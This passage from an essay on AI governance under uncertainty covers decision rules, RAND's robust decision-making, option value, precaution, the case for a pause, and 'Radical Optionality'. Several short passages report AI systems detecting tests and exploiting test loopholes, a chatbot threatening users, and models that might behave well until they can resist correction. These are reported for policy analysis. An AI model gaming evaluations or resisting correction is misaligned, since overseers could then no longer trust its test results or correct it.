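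These thresholds can help people who will never agree on *p*. One person puts the chance of danger at 5% and another at 60%. If the warning works, both should choose preparation, since both numbers lie between 4% and 74%. If it fails, the first should choose "no new rules" and the second should choose restriction. So they would do better to investigate whether warnings can be trusted than to keep arguing about the chance of danger.

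When the rules disagree, a statistician can work out what each one implies, but which one a country should adopt is a value judgement. Someone who uses maximin cares only about how bad things could get. The philosopher John Rawls defended maximin for choosing the basic institutions of a society, where people might have to live with the worst outcome for the rest of their lives. The economist John Harsanyi replied that a New Yorker who followed maximin would turn down a wonderful job in Chicago for a dull one at home, because the plane to Chicago might crash. Someone who uses minimax regret counts missed benefits as well as harms, so 70 points of lost cures weigh more than 60 points of lost safety. Someone who uses expected value will accept a chance of disaster if the likely gains are large enough.

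The scores depend on value judgements too. To give restriction a 30 in the fast and safe future, someone has to decide how much a delayed cure matters compared with a job saved.

### Robust decision-making

Real policies have many more than four possible futures, and the government doesn't start with a table of scores. Robust decision-making is a procedure for building the table and improving the policies in it. It grew out of arguments at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, about computer simulations of war. In 1982, while a British fleet was sailing to the Falkland Islands, sceptics at RAND challenged the modellers to predict the battle. The modellers declined, saying their simulations were for insight, not prediction. The sceptics wondered what insight they could get from a model whose predictions nobody trusted. RAND researchers later answered that a model can test a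 plan even if it can't predict the future, because analysts can run it thousands of times with different assumptions and see when the plan fails. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) presents this as the alternative to choosing a plan based on one best estimate.

In the late 2000s, for example, David Groves, Robert Lempert and other RAND researchers applied the procedure to water supply. They worked with the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which served about 800,000 people east of Los Angeles and whose long-term plan took little account of climate change.

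1. Frame the problem. The people involved list their aims, the actions they could take, the things they are unsure about, and how these affect one another. The agency wanted to meet demand for water at a reasonable cost. It did not know how much rain would fall, how much water it could import, or how much rain would soak into the ground and refill its wells.
2. Run the candidate policies through many futures. The researchers tested the agency's plan in 200 futures, each with a different combination of assumptions.
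3. Find where each policy fails. They counted a future as a failure if the cost of supplying water and coping with shortages exceeded $3.75 billion. The plan failed in 120 of the 200. A computer search then looked for the conditions that the failures had in common, and found three: a drier climate, a large effect of climate change on imports, and less rain reaching the groundwater.
4. Revise. The researchers added measures such as more efficient water use, more recycling and more storage underground. They also tested versions in which the agency would add these measures later if supplies ran low. The improved plans failed in far fewer futures.
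5. Compare the trade-offs. Managers could see how much extra effort each plan required now and which dangers it would remove. They could then ask how likely the bad conditions would have to be for the effort to be worthwhile.

People don't need probabilities until the last step. Even then, they only have to agree on whether the chance is above or below a threshold, as with the 4% and 25% in the invented example, which is usually much easier than agreeing on a number. This also changes what a public debate is about. A councillor who thinks climate change is exaggerated can still accept that the plan fails if the climate gets drier and imports fall, and may support a cheap precaution.

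The method is harder to apply to AI. The agency had decades of rainfall records and a good idea of what happens to a reservoir in a drought, but nobody has an equation for how a licensing law affects the chance that a company loses control of its systems. Analysts can try many equations, but if all of them leave out the same important effect, running them 10,000 times won't reveal it. The exercise would still show which assumptions matter most to the choice.

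### What researchers have done for AI

In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and two colleagues (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2018) look for policies that people with different values could accept. They assume that superintelligence is coming and ask how this should change people's political views, whatever those views are now. They call this a "vector field" approach because it gives each political position a direction in which to move, much as a weather map shows the wind direction at each point.

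Suppose someone thinks governments should place emphasis *X* on economic equality today. Under the special circumstances *Y* of a transition to superintelligence, the right emphasis would be some function of *X*, written *f*ʏ(*X*). The approach is useful only if *f* follows a pattern, such as "everyone should care somewhat more about this than they do now". If every ideology needed its own unrelated answer, *f* would be "nothing more than a lookup table".

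In discussing sudden wealth, Bostrom and colleagues consider a guaranteed income of $40,000 a year for everyone alive. It would cost 5% of world output if the economy were 50 to 75 times its size in 2017. At that cost, even someone who cares only slightly about poverty has a reason to support it, so a socialist and a libertarian could begin with very different views and both move towards it. By similar arguments, they conclude that policies for the transition should put extra weight on AI safety, on sharing benefits with everyone exposed to the risk, and on the ability to make decisions quickly, among other things.

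Bostrom and colleagues describe which directions policy should move in, but not how far. They favor fast progress, so that people alive today can benefit, and also caution during development. Speed counts against "restrict now" and caution counts against "no new rules", but a government needs to know which matters more. The approach also assumes that superintelligence will arrive, so it can't be used to judge the downsides of a policy if AI reached a plateau. Bostrom and colleagues leave concrete proposals to later work.

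Much of the later work consists of frameworks. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) recommends that policymakers be able to act early and expand their response, that rules adapt quickly to new conditions, and that risk thresholds reflect how complex systems behave. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, wants ministries, courts and regulators to make plans that remain usable whether AI progress slows, continues or accelerates up to 2030. His framework has six parts, from monitoring what AI can do to regularly revising the rules, and he says he hasn't tested it empirically. The principles are sensible, but neither work compares the results of different policies.

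*Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, comes closer to what RAND did for water. Its author wants to build open software that generates tens of thousands of AI futures, so that think tanks can see where their plans fail. The author compares this to preparing for a game of Othello by testing a general strategy in billions of games and studying the positions where it loses, whereas ordinary planning is like working out the opponent's most likely sequence of moves, which becomes useless as soon as the opponent does something else. The author knows of nobody doing this kind of modeling for AI governance.

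RAND itself has also used people instead of simulations. Girven reports that its staff ran nine crisis scenarios involving AGI a total of 52 times, with more than 1,400 hours of play by officials, researchers and business leaders, to find out which decisions and abilities a government would need. Such games can reveal that nobody knows who has the authority to shut down a data centre. But 52 games are too few to show how often a policy would fail, and the players may behave differently in a real crisis.

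The closest thing to a worked comparison is a small pilot by Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*. They asked which abilities a government would need in 28 scenarios involving loss of control, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. They rated whether each ability would help, whether it had a substitute and how much harm it might do to others. They then applied several decision rules to the same ratings. One counted the scenarios in which an ability helped without causing major harm, and another counted only those in which it stopped the crisis.

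Most of the rules produced nearly the same ranking, with the ability to mobilise institutions and act jointly with other countries near the top. The exception was the rule that counted only decisive action, under which mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios and containing a deployed AI system qualified in 32%, the highest share of any ability. If the agreement between the other rules holds up, a government could start some preparations before it has settled its attitude to risk. But the evidence for this agreement is weak, because the team rated only 13 of the 65 abilities it listed, and no more than two people rated each one. Mengesha and colleagues describe the numbers as illustrative.

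*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models human welfare in a range of AI scenarios. It finds that with a realistic aversion to risk, a benevolent planner would avoid developing transformative AI in nearly all of them unless it were almost completely safe. This finding applies when θ, the study's measure of risk aversion, is above 1. The equations cannot determine how averse to risk a country should be, but the standard formula in economics shows why the value of θ matters. If θ is 2, the welfare from consuming an amount *c* is −1/*c*. If today's consumption is 1, unlimited wealth would raise welfare from −1 to 0, and halving consumption would lower it from −1 to −2. A planner would therefore be indifferent between keeping today's consumption and tossing a coin for either unlimited wealth or half of today's consumption. If θ is 1, welfare is the logarithm of *c*, which has no upper limit, so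 the planner would gladly toss the coin.

None of these is a full quantitative study of the transition in the RAND sense. The pilot uses ratings instead of a simulation, and the economic model assumes a single planner with a single attitude to risk. Governments that want to compare a licensing law with a reporting law across a thousand AI futures have no study like the water study to consult.

### The case for resilience

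Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, favour a similar approach to policy, though they are sceptical about superintelligence. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did, because businesses and institutions take a long time to adopt new tools. They know that many experts disagree, and they don't think policymakers can resolve the dispute by compromising between the two views. Instead, they recommend policies that would help, or at least do no harm, if their own assumptions turned out to be wrong.

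For them this means resilience, or preparing society to limit the damage when something goes wrong and recover from it. They contrast it with nonproliferation, which tries to keep powerful AI in a few hands. They argue that nonproliferation would be hard to enforce and would create single points of failure, since everyone would depend on a few companies that might be hacked or make a mistake. The resilience measures they propose include better defences against cyberattacks, mandatory accident reporting, whistleblower protection, and more technical expertise in government.

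Most of these measures would be useful in all four futures of the invented example. Better cybersecurity, for instance, helps a country even if AI stops improving next year. But Narayanan and Kapoor also support some measures that they accept might make a superintelligence harder to control, such as openly releasing AI models to promote competition. Those measures could do serious harm in the fast and dangerous future. By their own standard of robustness, a government should adopt the first group before it has settled the argument about superintelligence, and treat the second as a bet that their view is right.

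Their case is qualitative, so they don't estimate how much resilience is enough. Recovery also requires that people survive and still have the power to act. A society can recover from a week without electricity, but might not recover from an AI system taking control of the army. Those who expect AI to be a normal technology regard this scenario as far-fetched, while others regard it as the main reason to have a policy. Resilience is a good policy on either view, but only the first group would consider it sufficient.

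### Who chooses the futures

Robust decision-making removes the need to agree on probabilities at the start, but someone has to decide which futures to include, which gives them a good deal of power over the answer. In the invented example, when the warning fails and all four futures count equally, preparation and "no new rules" tie at an average of 65. An analyst can break the tie by dividing one future into two, without changing the scores or any assumption about AI. If the analyst divides the dangerous future into one with a cyberattack and one with a pandemic, preparation wins by 53 to 52. If the analyst divides the fast and safe future instead, "no new rules" wins by 72 to 70.

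This trick doesn't work on maximin or minimax regret, because duplicating a future changes neither the worst score nor the largest regret. But changing the list of policies can change which one minimax regret selects. Suppose a lobbyist proposes a crash programme that scores 155 in the fast and safe future and 0 in the other three. Nobody would choose it, because its largest regret is 90. But it raises the best score in the fast and safe future from 100 to 155. If the warning fails, preparation now has a largest regret of 65 and "no new rules" still has 60, so adding the programme switches the rule's choice to "no new rules".

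Something similar has happened in practice, though not necessarily on purpose. In the mid-2000s, the United States government used 15 scenarios to work out what its emergency services should be able to do. According to Mengesha and colleagues, 12 of the 15 concerned terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities. In their own pilot, they try to avoid this problem by choosing the dimensions of the scenarios in advance, such as whether someone intends the harm and whether a human approves the decisive action, and then looking for a scenario to fit every combination. They admit that another team would have chosen other dimensions, and that giving every scenario the same weight isn't neutral, because the kinds of scenario that appear more often on the list then count for more. When they compared their scenarios with five futures that the British government had published, most fitted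 a world of rapid AI progress better than one of slow progress, so someone who expects slow progress could reasonably object to the whole exercise.

### What the list leaves out

Even an honest analyst cannot include a future that nobody has imagined. An influenza pandemic was at the top of the British government's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the government's plans did not anticipate a virus that spreads from people without symptoms, as COVID-19 did. The LessWrong proposal describes a similar shock in 2016, when people who had spent years debating whether an advanced AI could be confined learned of the founding of OpenAI, which seemed to them to have no intention of confining one.

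Testing a policy against more futures helps if the surprise resembles one of them. A government that has trained people to trace infections and built spare hospital capacity for influenza can use both against another disease. Testing more futures helps less if the surprise defeats all the prepared responses at once. This weakness is a reason to distrust any claim of robustness that doesn't come with a list of the futures in which somebody tested the policy. It doesn't justify returning to forecasts, because expected value has the same weakness.

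### Small chances of catastrophe

Even if a policy seems robust because it does well in 999 futures out of 1,000, people will want to know what happens in the last one. Satisficing can conceal this because it counts only whether a policy reaches the floor in each future, so a near miss and human extinction each count as one failure.

The difference affects the choice between restriction and preparation. If the warning works nine times out of ten, preparation averages 41 in the dangerous future. With the other futures equally likely, restriction has the higher expected value only if the chance of danger exceeds about 69%. If the warning works just as often but a failure means extinction, which people score at −1,000 instead of 5, preparation's average falls to about −60. Restriction then has the higher expected value once the chance of danger exceeds 26%.

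Analysts can deal with this by reporting the worst cases separately, as Mengesha and colleagues did. They found that only a few abilities were needed solely in the most severe scenarios, and all of these were ways to contain an AI system or the computers it runs on. But giving catastrophe absolute priority doesn't solve the problem, because restriction can also lead to disaster, for example if another country continues in secret and takes less care. If every policy carries some chance of extinction and people treat extinction as infinitely bad, every policy has the same infinitely bad expected value, so people can't use expected value to choose between them. They have to decide how much they would give up to make a catastrophe less likely, and they will disagree.

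### Opening the analysis to the public

The best reply to these objections is to let people outside the analysis change it. Lempert (2025) argues in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* that these methods can repair relations between experts, decision-makers and the public if all of them take part and use several models instead of one. A government could publish its scenarios, scores and decision rules before it chooses a policy. A trade union could add a future in which unemployment reaches 30%, and a patients' group could raise the estimated harm from delaying new drugs. The analysts would then run the comparison again and report which conclusions had changed. Opponents of preparation would have a better reason to accept it than an expert's assurance if it still performed best, and if it didn't, everyone would know which assumption to debate.

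This meets the first objection better than the others. If an analyst has divided the dangerous future into two, an opponent can expose this by dividing the safe one as well. A larger and more varied group will also think of more futures, though not all of them. But the LessWrong proposal warns that AI companies could use an open model to predict what safety groups will do and get to officials first. If many organisations used the same model, they could also all make the same mistake. Mengesha and colleagues are less worried about publishing scenarios, since theirs come from published sources and describe what governments must do, not how to carry out an attack.

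Participation can also shrink to consultation. To avoid this, a legislature would have to choose both the decision rule and the final policy in public. Its members could debate whether to accept a score of 30 in the safe future to avoid a 5 in the dangerous one, without needing to agree on when superintelligence will arrive. Voters who disliked the decision would know what risk the legislature had chosen to take.

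## The costs of acting too early and too late

In the invented example, the choice between restricting AI now and preparing to act on a warning depended on whether the warning would work. A legislature that restricts AI now may give up medicines and growth to prevent a danger that never existed. But preparing means waiting, and the legislature may discover that the danger is real only when nobody can remove it any more.

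### Collingridge's dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but don't know what it will do to society. Later they know, but by then industries, jobs and habits depend on it. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," he wrote, in a passage quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012). One of his examples was the car. In 1908 a government could easily have changed how people built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution cars would cause.

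Governments acted too late on pollution from cars. The chemist Arie Haagen-Smit traced the smog over Los Angeles to car exhaust around 1950, when the city had already been built around driving. Congress did not require deep cuts in exhaust emissions until 1970.

Britain had earlier made the opposite mistake. The Locomotive Act of 1865 limited self-propelled road vehicles to 4 miles an hour in the country and 2 in towns, and required someone to walk ahead with a red flag. Parliament wrote the law for heavy steam engines, which frightened horses and damaged roads. It dropped the flag in 1878 but kept the speed limits and the walking attendant until 1896, so they also applied to light petrol cars when those appeared. An early rule can become entrenched too, even after the machines it was written for have changed.

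Collingridge's dilemma describes a tendency that governments have often escaped. Parson's *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews several decades of experience and finds that control worked best in three kinds of case. In the first, the technology was new but did harm in a familiar way, such as by emitting a known pollutant. In the second, which includes nuclear power and aviation, nobody could calculate the risks well, but a limited number of competent operators could build in several layers of protection. The third was scientific research, which governments fund and can halt. In the 1970s, biologists suspended some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, assessed the dangers, and resumed with tighter laboratory rules. No catastrophe followed, though Parson accepts that the biologists may have been lucky.

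Control was harder when the harm arose in a way nobody had known about, when it depended on how people chose to use the technology, or when the technology was too loosely defined for a law to target. Parson puts AI in the last group. But the most advanced AI resembles nuclear power in that a handful of companies train it at large sites that inspectors could visit. That advantage disappears once a company publishes a model for anyone to download.

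### What it is worth to wait

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (Henry, 1974) show that when a decision cannot be undone and people will learn more later, delaying it has a benefit because it keeps the choice open. Economists call this benefit option value, or sometimes quasi-option value.

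Suppose a government can clear a forest for farming or keep it. Farming would bring in 50 units this decade and 50 in the next. The forest is worth 20 this decade, and next decade it will be worth 140 if scientists find a valuable medicine in it and nothing if they don't, with equal odds. A planner who has to decide now for both decades would compare 100 for farming with an expected 20 + 70 = 90 for the forest, and clear it.

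But the planner can also keep the forest for now and decide again in ten years. If scientists find the medicine, the government keeps the forest and gets 140. If they don't, it clears the forest and gets 50. The average is 95, which makes 115 with the 20 from the first decade, so waiting is better than clearing now. Option value is the gain from being able to use the new information:

option value = E[max(keep, clear)] − max(E[keep], E[clear]) = 95 − 70 = 25,

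where E means the average over the possible outcomes, and "keep" and "clear" are the values of each choice in the second decade. It can never be negative, because a planner who learns something useless can always make the choice they would have made without it. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, notes that generations of analysts had nevertheless replaced uncertain benefits with their averages, and admits that he was one of them.

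The argument depends on people learning while they wait. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains that delay gains nothing if they cannot. The argument is also stronger when only one of the choices is irreversible, as with the forest. Climate policy is more complicated because a government may be unable to recover the money it spends by acting early or to reverse the warming that occurs if it waits. The size of the effect also varies. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value justified more conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth.

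### A model of acting now or waiting

The choice over AI can be put in the same form. Suppose that restricting AI costs *K*, that an unrestrained danger would cost *H*, and that the danger is real with probability *p*. If it is real, a usable warning comes in time with probability *q*, and the government then restricts AI and avoids the harm. Restricting now costs *K* for certain. The expected cost of waiting is

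*p*[*qK* + (1 − *q*)*H*].

If *p* is 0.2, *K* is 10 and *H* is 100, restricting now costs 10. Waiting costs 20 if no warning ever comes and 2 if one always does. Waiting is cheaper when

*q* > (*H* − *K*/*p*) / (*H* − *K*),

which is about 0.56 with these numbers. If the harm is 1,000 instead of 100, it is about 0.96. The table gives the same threshold for the two people in the earlier example, who put the chance of danger at 5% and 60%.

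| Chance of danger | Waiting is cheaper if the harm is 100 and *q* exceeds | Waiting is cheaper if the harm is 1,000 and *q* exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Any value, even 0 | 0.81 |
| 20% | 0.56 | 0.96 |
| 60% | 0.93 | 0.99 |

When the harm is 1,000, these two people disagree about what to do only if *q* is between 0.81 and 0.99. If they think a warning is no more reliable than a coin toss, both should restrict now, even though one thinks the danger is twelve times as likely as the other does. So for very large harms, the reliability of warnings matters more than most of the disagreement about how likely the danger is.

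The model leaves out several things that could change the answer.

- False alarms. Officials may restrict a harmless system. If they do so in a quarter of the cases where there is no danger, waiting costs another 2 units, and the threshold for a harm of 100 rises from 0.56 to 0.67.
- Benefits lost for good. When a legislature lifts a restriction, that doesn't bring back people who died of a disease that AI would have cured in the meantime. Counting these losses might raise *K* to 25. That is more than waiting costs even if no warning ever comes, so with a harm of 100 it would always be better to wait.
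- Rules that cannot be undone. A cost of 10 may be right for a restriction that lasts five years. If the restriction turns out to be permanent, the cost might be 40. With a harm of 1,000, the threshold would then fall from 0.96 to 0.83.
- Entrenchment. The model gives early and late restriction the same price, but Collingridge's point was that late restriction costs more. If it costs 30, the threshold for a harm of 100 rises from 0.56 to 0.71.

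False alarms and entrenchment are reasons to act early, while permanent losses and permanent rules are reasons to wait. So a government can improve its position before it knows *p* by designing restrictions it can lift.

### The precautionary principle

Many environmental laws use a simpler guide, the precautionary principle, which has a weak and a strong form. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted in 1992, contains a weak form, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. A government can then act before it has proof, but it can still weigh the costs. The Wingspread Statement, which scientists, lawyers and campaigners drew up in 1998, is stronger. It calls for precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants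 to go ahead. If a legislature applied the strong form to superintelligence, a company would have to show that its system was safe before building it.

The weak form is hard to reject. In the model, restriction can be the better choice even when the chance of danger is only 20%, well short of proof.

The usual objection to the strong form, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein has pressed, is that restrictions carry risks too. A principle that forbids anything that might cause serious harm would also forbid many of the restrictions it is supposed to justify. For example, a country that rejected nuclear power as a precaution and burned coal instead would probably have caused more deaths than it prevented. Parson cites estimates that the Chernobyl disaster killed about 35 people at the time and will eventually kill about 4,000 through cancer. Pollution from American coal plants killed an estimated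 13,200 people in 2010 alone. Emergency precautions can also kill. About 50 ill and elderly people died because of the 2011 evacuation around the Fukushima nuclear plant, whereas the projected number of radiation deaths among the public was close to zero. That number was low partly because of the evacuation, so it may still have been the right decision.

A defender of the strong form could reply that the burden of proof should fall on whoever might cause an irreversible catastrophe, and that a delayed cure, however sad, doesn't belong in the same category as human extinction. This is persuasive when only one option could end in catastrophe, but much less so if a less careful rival would continue development, because restriction could then end in catastrophe too.

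### How much evidence to demand

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the problem of timing the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. Governments may entrench ineffective or even harmful measures if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait for conclusive evidence. Collingridge worried that evidence would come after a technology had become entrenched. With AI, it may also come after a more capable system has replaced the one researchers studied.

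The evidence can be misleading as well as late. Bengio and colleagues report that AI systems have more often been able to detect when they are being tested and to exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release. That would lower *q* in the model. A clean test result is also weaker evidence of safety for an AI system than for a drug, because a drug cannot detect that it is in a clinical trial.

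Some researchers think the main danger is acting on weak evidence. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and 16 co-authors argued in 2024 that governments should adopt "highly committal policy" only when the evidence for the risks meets a high standard. They developed the case further in 2025 with three more co-authors. They want governments to look at marginal risk, meaning the danger that AI adds to what people can already do with tools such as search engines. Evidence also helps show where to intervene. For example, if making a weapon requires buying biological materials, checks on the companies that sell them may prevent more attacks than limits on an AI model, and would also stop attackers who don't use AI.

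Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, worry that a high standard of evidence will become an excuse for delay. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress that it should not act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". Fossil fuel companies later appealed to uncertainty in a similar way. The available evidence can also be biased in ways that hide risks. Companies decide what to disclose, and Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing chatbot had threatened users in 2023. Some harms are also much easier to measure than others. And there is no evidence of an unprecedented disaster until it happens. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, completed nine missions before it broke apart on its tenth.

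Casper and colleagues distinguish between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, and process regulation, which limits how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring companies to print nutrition facts is process regulation. They accept that a lack of evidence can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but see it as a reason to introduce process rules sooner, because such rules produce the missing evidence. Their 15 proposals include registering advanced models with the government, having outsiders assess the risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting whistleblowers.

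In the model, with a 20% chance of danger and a harm of 100, the expected loss from waiting is 11 if a warning comes half the time (*q* = 0.5), slightly more than the loss of 10 from restricting now. If better information raised *q* to 0.9, the loss from waiting would fall to 3.8, so a government should be willing to spend up to 6.2 units on that information rather than restrict now. But with a harm of 1,000, the loss from waiting would still be 21.8, so even very good monitoring would not be a substitute for restriction.

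The two camps want many of the same things. In 2025, Bommasani and his co-authors also called for testing before release, more disclosure, monitoring of harms afterwards and legal protection for outside researchers. They acknowledged that the tobacco industry had used inconclusive studies to delay regulation. The camps still disagree about when a government may ban something or order a company to stop. The 2024 article called for strong evidence first, while Casper and colleagues think such demands have often served the industries facing regulation. Legislatures could now pass the measures both camps support without settling this disagreement.

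### Whether a pause keeps options open

Supporters and opponents of a pause in developing more capable AI both claim to be keeping options open. Supporters point out that a society can still build superintelligence after waiting, but may be unable to go back once it has built it. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) argues that slowing an intelligence explosion (very fast recursive self-improvement) would delay many pivotal decisions at once and give people more time to react. Opponents reply that a pause destroys other options, since people who die while waiting for a cure lose theirs for good, and a country that stops may never catch up with a rival that carries on.

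Both arguments can be correct, just as the two irreversible losses in climate policy can both be real. Whether option value favours a pause therefore depends on which losses are harder to reverse, and on what people would learn or do with the extra time.

The forest example assumed that scientists would learn about the medicine whether or not the government cleared any land. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calls this assumption "independent learning". It is partly true of AI. During a pause, researchers could study existing models and develop better tests. But some facts about more capable systems may be impossible to learn until someone builds them. If the important facts are of this kind, a long pause would preserve the option not to build these systems but wouldn't help anyone decide whether to build them.

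A pause could be useful even if researchers learned nothing from it, because it would give governments time to act on what is already known. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) warns that superintelligence could discover new threats much faster than people can defend against them, since defence often requires coordinated changes across society. Fire safety, for example, depends on building materials, inspections and fire brigades as well as on knowing what burns. Nielsen also doubts that people can speed up the benefits of science without speeding up the dangers, because both come from the same knowledge. Someone who understands viruses well enough to design a better gene therapy also knows more about how to design a deadly virus.

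Rivals are the biggest difficulty for a pause. Suppose a pause would prevent the danger only with probability *r*, because another country may carry on, and that *r* is the same whether the pause comes now or later. The decision is then the same as in the original model with a harm of *rH*. If *H* is 1,000 and *r* is 0.1, *rH* is 100 and the threshold falls from 0.96 to 0.56. A one-sided pause can still be worthwhile, but the case for it is much weaker. It could also increase the danger by putting a more reckless developer in the lead.

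Forethought recognizes that if the United States slowed down, China could go fast in the hope of overtaking it before anyone noticed, and that laws against software improvements would be hard to enforce. But it gives two reasons for hope. Leaders who already hold power have little to gain from an explosion that could overturn the political order, and each country's spies would probably discover if the other was cheating. One country could also build a large enough lead to stop without being overtaken. The four-month gap between American and Chinese models estimated earlier suggests that the current lead may allow only a short pause. Forethought acknowledges that a larger lead would bring its own danger, because a single project with no rivals could end up with enough power to rule autocratically. That would preserve the option to pause but weaken the public's ability to change course later.

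Restarting may be difficult as well. A temporary pause can become permanent if politicians fear being blamed for ending it. It could also end too abruptly. If companies kept buying chips during the pause, they could train much larger models as soon as it ended, and progress that would have taken years might arrive in months.

### The facts in dispute

The choice between a pause and continued development turns on at least four questions of fact:

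- Will dangerous systems give a usable warning? If they fail in small, visible ways first, waiting is fairly safe. If they behave well until they are powerful enough to resist correction, it isn't. Researchers can test part of this now by training models with hidden flaws and checking whether independent auditors find them.
- What would people learn during a pause? A pause is more useful if work on existing models tells researchers how their successors will behave. They can check how well past results carried over from one generation to the next.
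- Would rivals stop too, and could anyone tell if they didn't? Negotiators can find out whether other governments are interested, and engineers can find out how easy it is to hide a large training run.
- Which choices could people reverse? That depends on how quickly a country could regain a lost lead, whether a legislature could lift a restriction, and whether a company could withdraw a system that millions of people relied on.

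A warning is also usable only if the government can act on it. If officials don't recognise the evidence, or have no legal power to halt a project, *q* is zero however clear the warning is. Radical Optionality starts from this problem and proposes building the capacity to govern AI before writing detailed rules for it.

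## Building the capacity to govern before writing detailed rules

The idea that governments should prepare to make good decisions about a technology, instead of settling everything in advance, is older than AI. John von Neumann, a mathematician who had worked on the atomic bomb and the early computer, argued in *Can We Survive Technology?* (1955) that inventions had outgrown the countries that had to manage them. He thought faster machines had mostly let people do things over a larger area, not in less time, because human reactions and habits still limited how fast things could be done. By the 1950s a war could affect the whole planet, so there was no room left to expand.

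Fabius Maximus' *One of humanity's greatest minds shows us the 21st century* (2018) reprints a passage in which von Neumann considered two master plans. One was to ban the most dangerous technologies. He rejected it because useful and harmful techniques are so closely related that even military secrecy separates them for only about five years. A ban would also have to be worldwide, and an authority strong enough to enforce it could exist only if countries had already settled their quarrels. The other plan, which he would have preferred, was to abolish war, but the revulsion against war that followed the First World War had not survived a serious crisis twenty years later. That left "a long sequence of small, correct decisions". He also expected people to need new political institutions. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Of Historical Note* also reprints his closing lines, which warn that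 most first guesses about how technology changes politics are wrong.

His own mistaken guesses support the warning. He thought energy might be free within a few decades and that people would be altering the climate on purpose. His case against bans has held up less well. The 1987 Montreal Protocol successfully restricted the chemicals destroying the ozone layer, partly because manufacturers could switch to substitutes. But it is much harder to separate the dangerous uses of a general-purpose AI model from the useful ones.

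His advice has its own weakness when applied to superintelligence. If AI systems take over AI research, human reactions will no longer set its pace, and there may not be time for a long sequence of decisions. The decisions also have to be correct, which requires people who understand the problem and have the power to act.

### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, propose that governments acquire those people and powers now. Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock work at the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation. They want governments to avoid overregulating AI in the short term while they build the institutions they would need to regulate it well later. Their argument has four assumptions:

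1. There is a real possibility that transformative AI, which would change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, will arrive within ten years.
2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what benefits and risks they will bring, or how society should handle them.
3. A technology this powerful, with military as well as civilian uses, will inevitably need some government oversight.
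4. Building the institutions to provide it takes years, so governments can't wait until the technology exists.

Even fairly slow forecasts come close to supporting the assumption about timing. Those of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts imply a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. The assumption of uncertainty needs no further defence here. To support the assumption about oversight, Winter and Bullock point out that hardly anyone would let private citizens buy nuclear weapons. They claim that the government will "inevitably" have to step in, but even a good chance of that is a reason to prepare.

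Britain founded its AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute, or AISI) in 2023, and by the end of 2024 the institute was testing models from OpenAI and Anthropic before their release. A government with money and a prime minister's attention can therefore build a working institution faster than "years" suggests. But a year or more is too long if superintelligence follows automated research within a year, as in the fast future described earlier.

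Winter and Bullock have some sympathy for people who want to leave AI to the market, and agree that excessive caution about nuclear power caused probably hundreds of thousands of deaths. But they argue that the market view implicitly assumes AI won't become very capable. If AI turns out to be as important in war as nuclear fission, governments will regulate it even if libertarians object. A government that hasn't prepared may do so harshly and incompetently, so even a company that dislikes regulation has a reason to want competent regulators.

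Their main objection to restricting AI early is that governments are bad at predicting technology. In 1992, for example, Congress passed a law on home taping that the personal computer soon made mostly obsolete. Caleb Watney, head of public policy at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, gives an example from AI safety in *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*, written in July 2026. Two or three years earlier, the consensus was that developers should train models on alignment research so that the models would understand what people wanted. The emerging view is that developers should leave that research out of the training data, because it can teach models to evade the safeguards it describes. If a legislature had made the earlier advice compulsory, the law might now be making AI more dangerous.

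This is a good argument against rules that depend on technical detail. It is weaker against a temporary halt, which requires little foresight about engineering but does require a judgement about rivals and lost benefits. Winter and Bullock doubt that restrictions in democracies would reduce the long-run danger, because research would continue in authoritarian states. They also rely on a rule of thumb that new technologies have usually done more good than harm. That is weak evidence about superintelligence, because no earlier invention could outwit its makers and because people can only consult the historical record in a world that survived its inventions.

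Finally, they argue that measures to build governing capacity can pass now, whereas an international ban on developing the most advanced models has no realistic chance of becoming law soon. California and New York, for example, have passed laws that make AI developers publish their safety policies. Someone who wants a ban can campaign for it and support such measures in the meantime.

### Whether almost any spending is justified

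The word "radical" refers to the scale of the commitment. Winter and Bullock see almost no limit to the money, effort and political influence that governments should devote to keeping their options open. They argue that even a 5% chance of some benefit would justify the spending a thousand times over.

Let *p* be the chance that a measure works, *d* the amount by which it then raises the probability of a good transition, and *V* the value of a good transition compared with a bad one. The measure is worth its cost *C* if

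*p* × *d* × *V* > *C*.

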